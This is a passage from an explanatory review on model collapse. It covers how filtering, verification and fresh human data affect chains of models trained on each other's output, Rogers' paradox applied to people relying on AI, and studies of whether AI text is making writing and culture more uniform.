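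Even a single proof can mix several meanings of "model collapse." Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the *Nature* paper's bell-curve theorem, the distance from the original data grows because the mean drifts at random, not because the variance shrinks.

They then ask which scenarios match how leading developers train models. Developers keep old data, try to improve data quality and use ever more text. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios avoidable, but they call the threat to the tails "very real". Schaeffer also co-wrote both papers on accumulation, and Kazdan co-wrote one of them. The position paper is therefore one side's assessment of the debate, which makes its concession about the tails more telling.

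Average error can hide such losses. Suppose rare names and facts make up one token in 1,000, and a new model gives each of them a hundredth of the probability the previous model did. The new model has nearly forgotten them, yet if nothing else changes, its overall perplexity is only about 0.5% higher. A slight improvement on common words would cancel that out. Most of the evidence on accumulation is based on average error, so it is strong evidence against runaway decline but only weak evidence against the loss of rare knowledge.

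### Choosing what to copy

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it. Le treats a filter as a rule for whom to copy, which researchers on cultural evolution call a social learning strategy. Some learners conform by favoring whatever is common, and others copy the best performer. Critical learners test what they have copied against the world and correct it if it fails.

Filters that keep the most typical text are conformist. In Le's OPT-125m chain, one such filter left only 5% of the rare words. It also made the text more repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 from keeping a random half of the text.

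The effect depends on the model and the filter. Le tried five filters on the word-counting models and got these results for Darwin's book after 12 generations.

| Text that the filter keeps | Rare words kept | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| Most probable according to the model itself | 0.24 | 7.9 times |
| Most probable according to a model of other human text | 0.02 | 11.2 times |
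| Most similar to human word sequences | 0.03 | 107.5 times |
| Richest in rare words | 0.56 | 12.3 times |

Choosing text by the model's own probabilities did no more harm than choosing at random in this case. Le's explanation is that transformers, the type of network behind OPT-125m and modern chatbots, rank whole lines of text more sharply than word counts do. Choosing text by its resemblance to human writing did much worse, even though it brought in a human standard, because rare content resembles little else. Favoring rare words preserved more of them, but also the errors around them.

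A filter can also work against conformity. Drayson and colleagues prevented collapse in their experiments by using a detector of machine-generated text to select training data. Le suggests that this works because the detector penalises patterns that models overuse.

Verification selects text for correctness. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the accepted answers will be correct, so the next model learns from better data than the previous one produced. A random filter would leave the figure at 60%. The checker improves the data because it has information the model lacks.

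In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in theory that an external verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse and may even turn decline into improvement. Le cites their finding that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level. Feng and colleagues (2025) studied checking synthetic data against known answers. Le also counts this as critical learning, but did not test such a filter.

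Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, challenge the idea that the check has to come from outside. They show that error grows exponentially in their setting without enough real data, and propose that models verify their own output instead. This could stop mistakes from compounding, but it could not restore a fact that has vanished from both the model and its data.

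External checks, such as a calculator or a set of software tests, can reject a wrong answer, but they can't detect that a model has stopped writing about an obscure subject. Checking is also easiest where there is a clear right answer, as in mathematics and programming, but much of the web's rare content is local history, unusual phrasing or personal experience.

### Current practice

Developers collect some synthetic data by accident and make some on purpose. When they make it themselves, they know its source and can choose which model generates it, how much of the training data it makes up, and how it is checked. TinyStories shows that this can work. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write coherent, simple English from stories written by much stronger models. This involved one round of copying from stronger models, rather than many rounds among models of similar ability.

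Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, propose a more cautious method, in which a model changes individual tokens in human text and leaves most of each passage as it was. They prove that, in a simplified setting, error stays bounded, and they report that using the edited text in pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning produced better models. The method needs a human original for every passage, which limits how much text it can add on subjects with little human writing.

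Whether synthetic data helps also depends on how much real data a developer already has. Kazdan and colleagues found that a small amount of synthetic data reduced error when real data were scarce, while any amount increased it when real data were plentiful. Synthetic text might therefore improve a model's handling of a poorly documented field but worsen its handling of ordinary English prose.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the standard protection is to keep human data in the training mix. The book also cites evidence that models become more fragile when their synthetic data come from only a few sources. This is a concern for the web, where a few popular chatbots probably write much of the AI text.

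None of these studies measures whether leading models are losing rare knowledge. One could test this directly by quizzing successive models on the same obscure facts, taken from human text written before 2022, and counting how many each model gets right.

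## How reliance on AI could narrow human knowledge and culture

Fresh data can stop a chain of models from losing knowledge, but only if people keep writing down things they have found out for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot and then publishes its answer adds human-written text to the web without adding new information. The more people do this, the less the next model can learn from them.

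### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, studied a similar problem in an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Snerdwumps need to know which behavior suits their environment, which sometimes changes. Some use individual learning and find out for themselves at some risk, as a rat does when it tries a new food that could be poisonous. Others use social learning and copy a member of the previous generation. Copying works well while it is rare, because most of the snerdwumps being copied have just checked the environment themselves. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older.

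Suppose that knowing the right behavior is worth 1, finding it out costs 0.3, copying is free, and the environment changes with probability u = 0.05 per generation. If a share p of the population copies, Rogers' formula gives each copier an average benefit of

(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

| Share who copy | Benefit to a copier | Benefit to an individual learner | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
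| Almost none | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The population would do best if about 60% copied. But at that point copiers still do better than individual learners, because copying takes less effort, so it keeps spreading until about 88% copy. Everyone then gets 0.70, the same as if nobody copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

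Rogers argued that if culture benefits humans, the benefit must come from something his model leaves out. One candidate is critical learning, in which individuals check what they copy. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) used simulations to show that critical learning can resolve the paradox, though plain copying beat it under some conditions. They also found that when individuals interact only with their neighbors, copying can spread even while it makes the population worse off than individual learning would.

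Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to this kind of simulation. In each round, the AI took on the average knowledge of the whole population, and anyone could then learn from it without penalty. The population again ended up no better informed than if everyone had learned alone, because the AI made copying easier but added no knowledge beyond what people had already found out.

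### Facts that go out of date

Imperfect copying loses facts that are still true. Rogers' paradox is a different problem because it depends on faithful copying of outdated facts. Le tested this second problem on OPT-125m, using 2,000 fictional people who each lived in one of 50 cities. Between model generations, each person moved to another city with a fixed probability. Each training dataset mixed text from the previous model with fresh text that gave people's current cities. The fresh text mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. After training, Le tested which city the model gave for each person.

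As in the experiment with research abstracts, some chains restarted from the original pretrained model in every generation, while in others each model started with the previous model's weights. These are the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10.

| Facts that change per generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Inherited: correct | Inherited: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
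| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Accuracy fell and outdated answers rose as facts changed faster. Models trained only on fresh text got about 53% right at every rate of change, with at most 3% outdated answers. Because inherited weights preserve old facts whether or not they are still true, the models that had them gave outdated answers for 21% of people at the 40% rate, compared with 8% for the restarted models. The models with inherited weights were still more accurate overall, because the restarted models gave some other wrong city for about 80% of people.

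Le predicted much of this by adding the rate of change to the plateau formula. Le measured the supply of fresh facts and the fidelity of copying in the unchanging world, then used these measurements to predict the accuracy of restarted models in the changing one. The average error was 0.023 for facts that the text mentioned a few times. The method failed for the most common facts and for models with inherited weights.

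New subjects and vocabulary did not cause the same trouble. When Le replaced the training text with newer research abstracts in every generation, the models did little worse than when the text stayed the same. New technical terms don't make old ones false the way a new address makes the previous one false.

### When people ask instead of finding out

Le also built a mathematical model in which people's choices determine how much fresh data there is. A correct fact is worth 1. People who find it out for themselves are always right but lose 0.3 in doing so, which leaves a gain of 0.7. People who ask the AI lose nothing, so their average gain equals its accuracy. Both groups write down what they believe, and the next AI learns from it.

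If the AI is more than 70% accurate, people do better by asking it than by finding things out themselves, so more people ask. Fewer people then supply current facts, and the next AI is less accurate. If accuracy drops below 70%, people go back to finding things out themselves. Accuracy therefore settles at 70%, a value that depends only on what people give up to find things out themselves.

Suppose that copying is faithful and 5% of facts change before people use the AI. If a share f of the data is fresh, accuracy stays at 0.70 when

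0.70 = 0.95 × (f + 0.70 × (1 − f)).

This gives f = 0.12, so about 12% of the data must be fresh. This matches the share of snerdwumps that learned individually in the example above, because the two models have the same equilibrium.

The required share is higher if copying also loses facts. If only 80% of facts survive each copy, Le's formula gives 32% when nothing changes and 40% when 5% of facts change. Text that AI publishes directly also raises the share. If such text makes up 30% of the training data and copying is faithful, 18% of people have to find things out for themselves, instead of 12%. An AI that always repeats the majority view in its data needs 32% fresh data, because a new fact stays in the minority for longer.

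The paradox weakens if the cost of finding things out varies from person to person. When Le spread the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, with 30% of the data coming directly from AI, accuracy settled at 0.81 and the average payoff at 0.84, compared with an average payoff of 0.70 without AI. People with costs below 0.19 kept finding things out for themselves and gained nothing from the AI, while everyone else benefited.

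Checking answers can resolve the paradox even when finding out the truth takes everyone the same effort, provided that checking takes little effort. Suppose that checking an answer lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, finding out the truth lowers it by 0.3, and people who check find out the truth only if the answer is wrong. At an accuracy of 0.70, checking yields 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.86, compared with 0.70 for either asking without checking or always finding out the truth. Checking therefore spreads, and the new facts it produces improve the next AI. The population settles into a stable mixture of people who check and people who simply ask, with accuracy and average payoff both at 0.93. If checking lowered the payoff by 0.21 or more, it would no longer be worthwhile, and the paradox would return.

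Le tested these predictions only in simulations. The model also assumes that people notice how accurate the AI is. If they overestimated this, they would keep asking the AI even after its accuracy fell below 0.70, and could end up worse off than without it.

### Models in which people end up worse off

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) assume that AI output gets worse as more people use AI. In their model, two people share the benefit of a joint product, and each can work, use AI or do nothing. AI helps with tasks that people would otherwise leave undone, such as transcribing recordings. For tasks people would do anyway, AI always reduces welfare if its quality falls so steeply with use that some people keep working without it. Someone who switches to AI saves effort, but their partner shares the loss of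 quality. In one of the paper's examples, half the population ends up using AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The steep fall in quality is an assumption, though, and experiments on keeping old data and filtering new data suggest that developers can prevent at least some of it.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks whether people would seek out rare knowledge once AI had made common knowledge cheaper. In the simulation, 25 people can sample either the full range of knowledge or an AI version that omits the tails, where rare knowledge lies. Public knowledge consists of the latest 100 samples. After nine generations, its distance from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when the AI version was no cheaper, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper.

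In the simulation, the narrowing keeps getting worse only because each new generation assumes the knowledge it inherits is all there is. Without that assumption, the tails become thinner and then stabilize. The damage is also smaller when people learn quickly that rare knowledge is valuable, or when the AI omits only the most extreme ideas. The simulation therefore shows that knowledge could collapse under certain conditions, but it doesn't test whether those conditions hold.

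### Whether culture is already becoming more uniform

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked for signs of narrowing on the web. They took 33 monthly samples of newly published English pages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and used a detector to estimate how much of each sample AI had written or edited. They tested whether six expected changes correlated with the amount of AI text. To measure factual errors, they had 50 people check claims from the pages against outside sources.

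| Feature of the pages | Expected change | Correlation with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | Rise | 0.47 |
| Positive tone | Rise | 0.56 |
| False statements | Rise | −0.19 |
| Links to other sites | Fall | −0.12 |
| Wordy, repetitive text | Rise | −0.02 |
| Similarity in style | Rise | 0.24 |

Only the correlations with meaning and tone were statistically significant. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were, but pages in both groups had very little in common. AI pages scored 0.070 and human pages 0.053, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. The correlations are not enough to establish that AI text caused the changes, because much else on the web changed over the same period.

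The other four harms could still be real, despite the lack of evidence for them. With 33 samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so Dolezal and colleagues could have missed a modest change. This matters most for style, where 83% of the US adults they surveyed believed that AI was replacing individual voices with a uniform one. Their measure of style is also unclear, because they describe it in one place as overlap between three-letter sequences and in another as a comparison of style embeddings, which are numerical summaries of how texts are written.

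Using several chatbots instead of one may add less variety than expected. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

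Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues did not compare AI answers with human ones. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Shared subject matter therefore explains much, but not all, of the similarity.

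Human answers might be repetitive too. In a test by Schaeffer and colleagues, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors for time, and about 80% compared it to a river, but people have used that image since Heraclitus. The team tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers for comparison, then discarded the answers because it suspected that AI had written most of them.

Experiments on people's own writing give more direct evidence. In an early study from 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that when people received story ideas from AI, readers rated their stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) compared people who wrote alone, did most of the writing with AI assistance, or let AI take the lead. When AI took the lead, argumentative essays on the same topic were less diverse than in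 either of the other groups, and stories also became less diverse. AI can therefore benefit individual writers while reducing the variety of what they write as a group.

### Similar texts and lost variants

Neither kind of study shows that anything has disappeared for good. A metaphor becomes rarer if most people choose the same alternative, but anyone who still knows the metaphor can bring it back. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 of the original answers about time and found that 90% mentioned a river, but the answers also contained 144 different comparisons, or 78 when they excluded one model that tended to answer with long lists.

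Rare ideas can also become more common again if people ask for them. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for more original metaphors on 12 topics, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the request mainly spread the answers more evenly over ideas the models were already producing.

Written variants can survive in archives for centuries without anyone using them. A craft or a way of speaking is more vulnerable, because it can vanish if people stop practicing it before anyone records it. Peterson adds that an archive does little good if everyone thinks it isn't worth consulting. People could then lose knowledge even though the text survives, but measuring this would require tracking what people know and use over many years. The experiments on writing compare texts from a single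 period, and the web study covers less than three years.

### Machines as a source of variety

In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues argued that machines copy culture, create new variants and help select which ones spread. They called the result "machine culture". The same year, Shin and colleagues found an example in the board game Go, where human players made more novel moves after AI had surpassed the best humans.

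Go is a favorable case because a program can discover moves by playing against itself, and the result of the game shows whether they work. The program can therefore give people information nobody had before. A chatbot has no test as clear as winning for whether a new metaphor is good. The Go study is good evidence that AI can widen human culture where success is easy to test, but weaker evidence about fiction or everyday conversation.

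Even when AI rewrites existing text, the result is not always more uniform. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that AI-generated news articles were, on average, less similar to human-written articles. Their similarity scores also varied less, so the AI may have differed from human reporting in much the same way each time.

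The effects may also vary across the web. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained chains of models for 20 generations on Twitter and Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles, adding both human and model-written text in each generation. Quality and diversity fell much more for some collections than for others, and the models' output on one site depended mostly on the human text from that site. Political bias could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the leaning of the human posts. An average for the whole web could therefore hide a sharp loss of variety in one community if other communities changed little.
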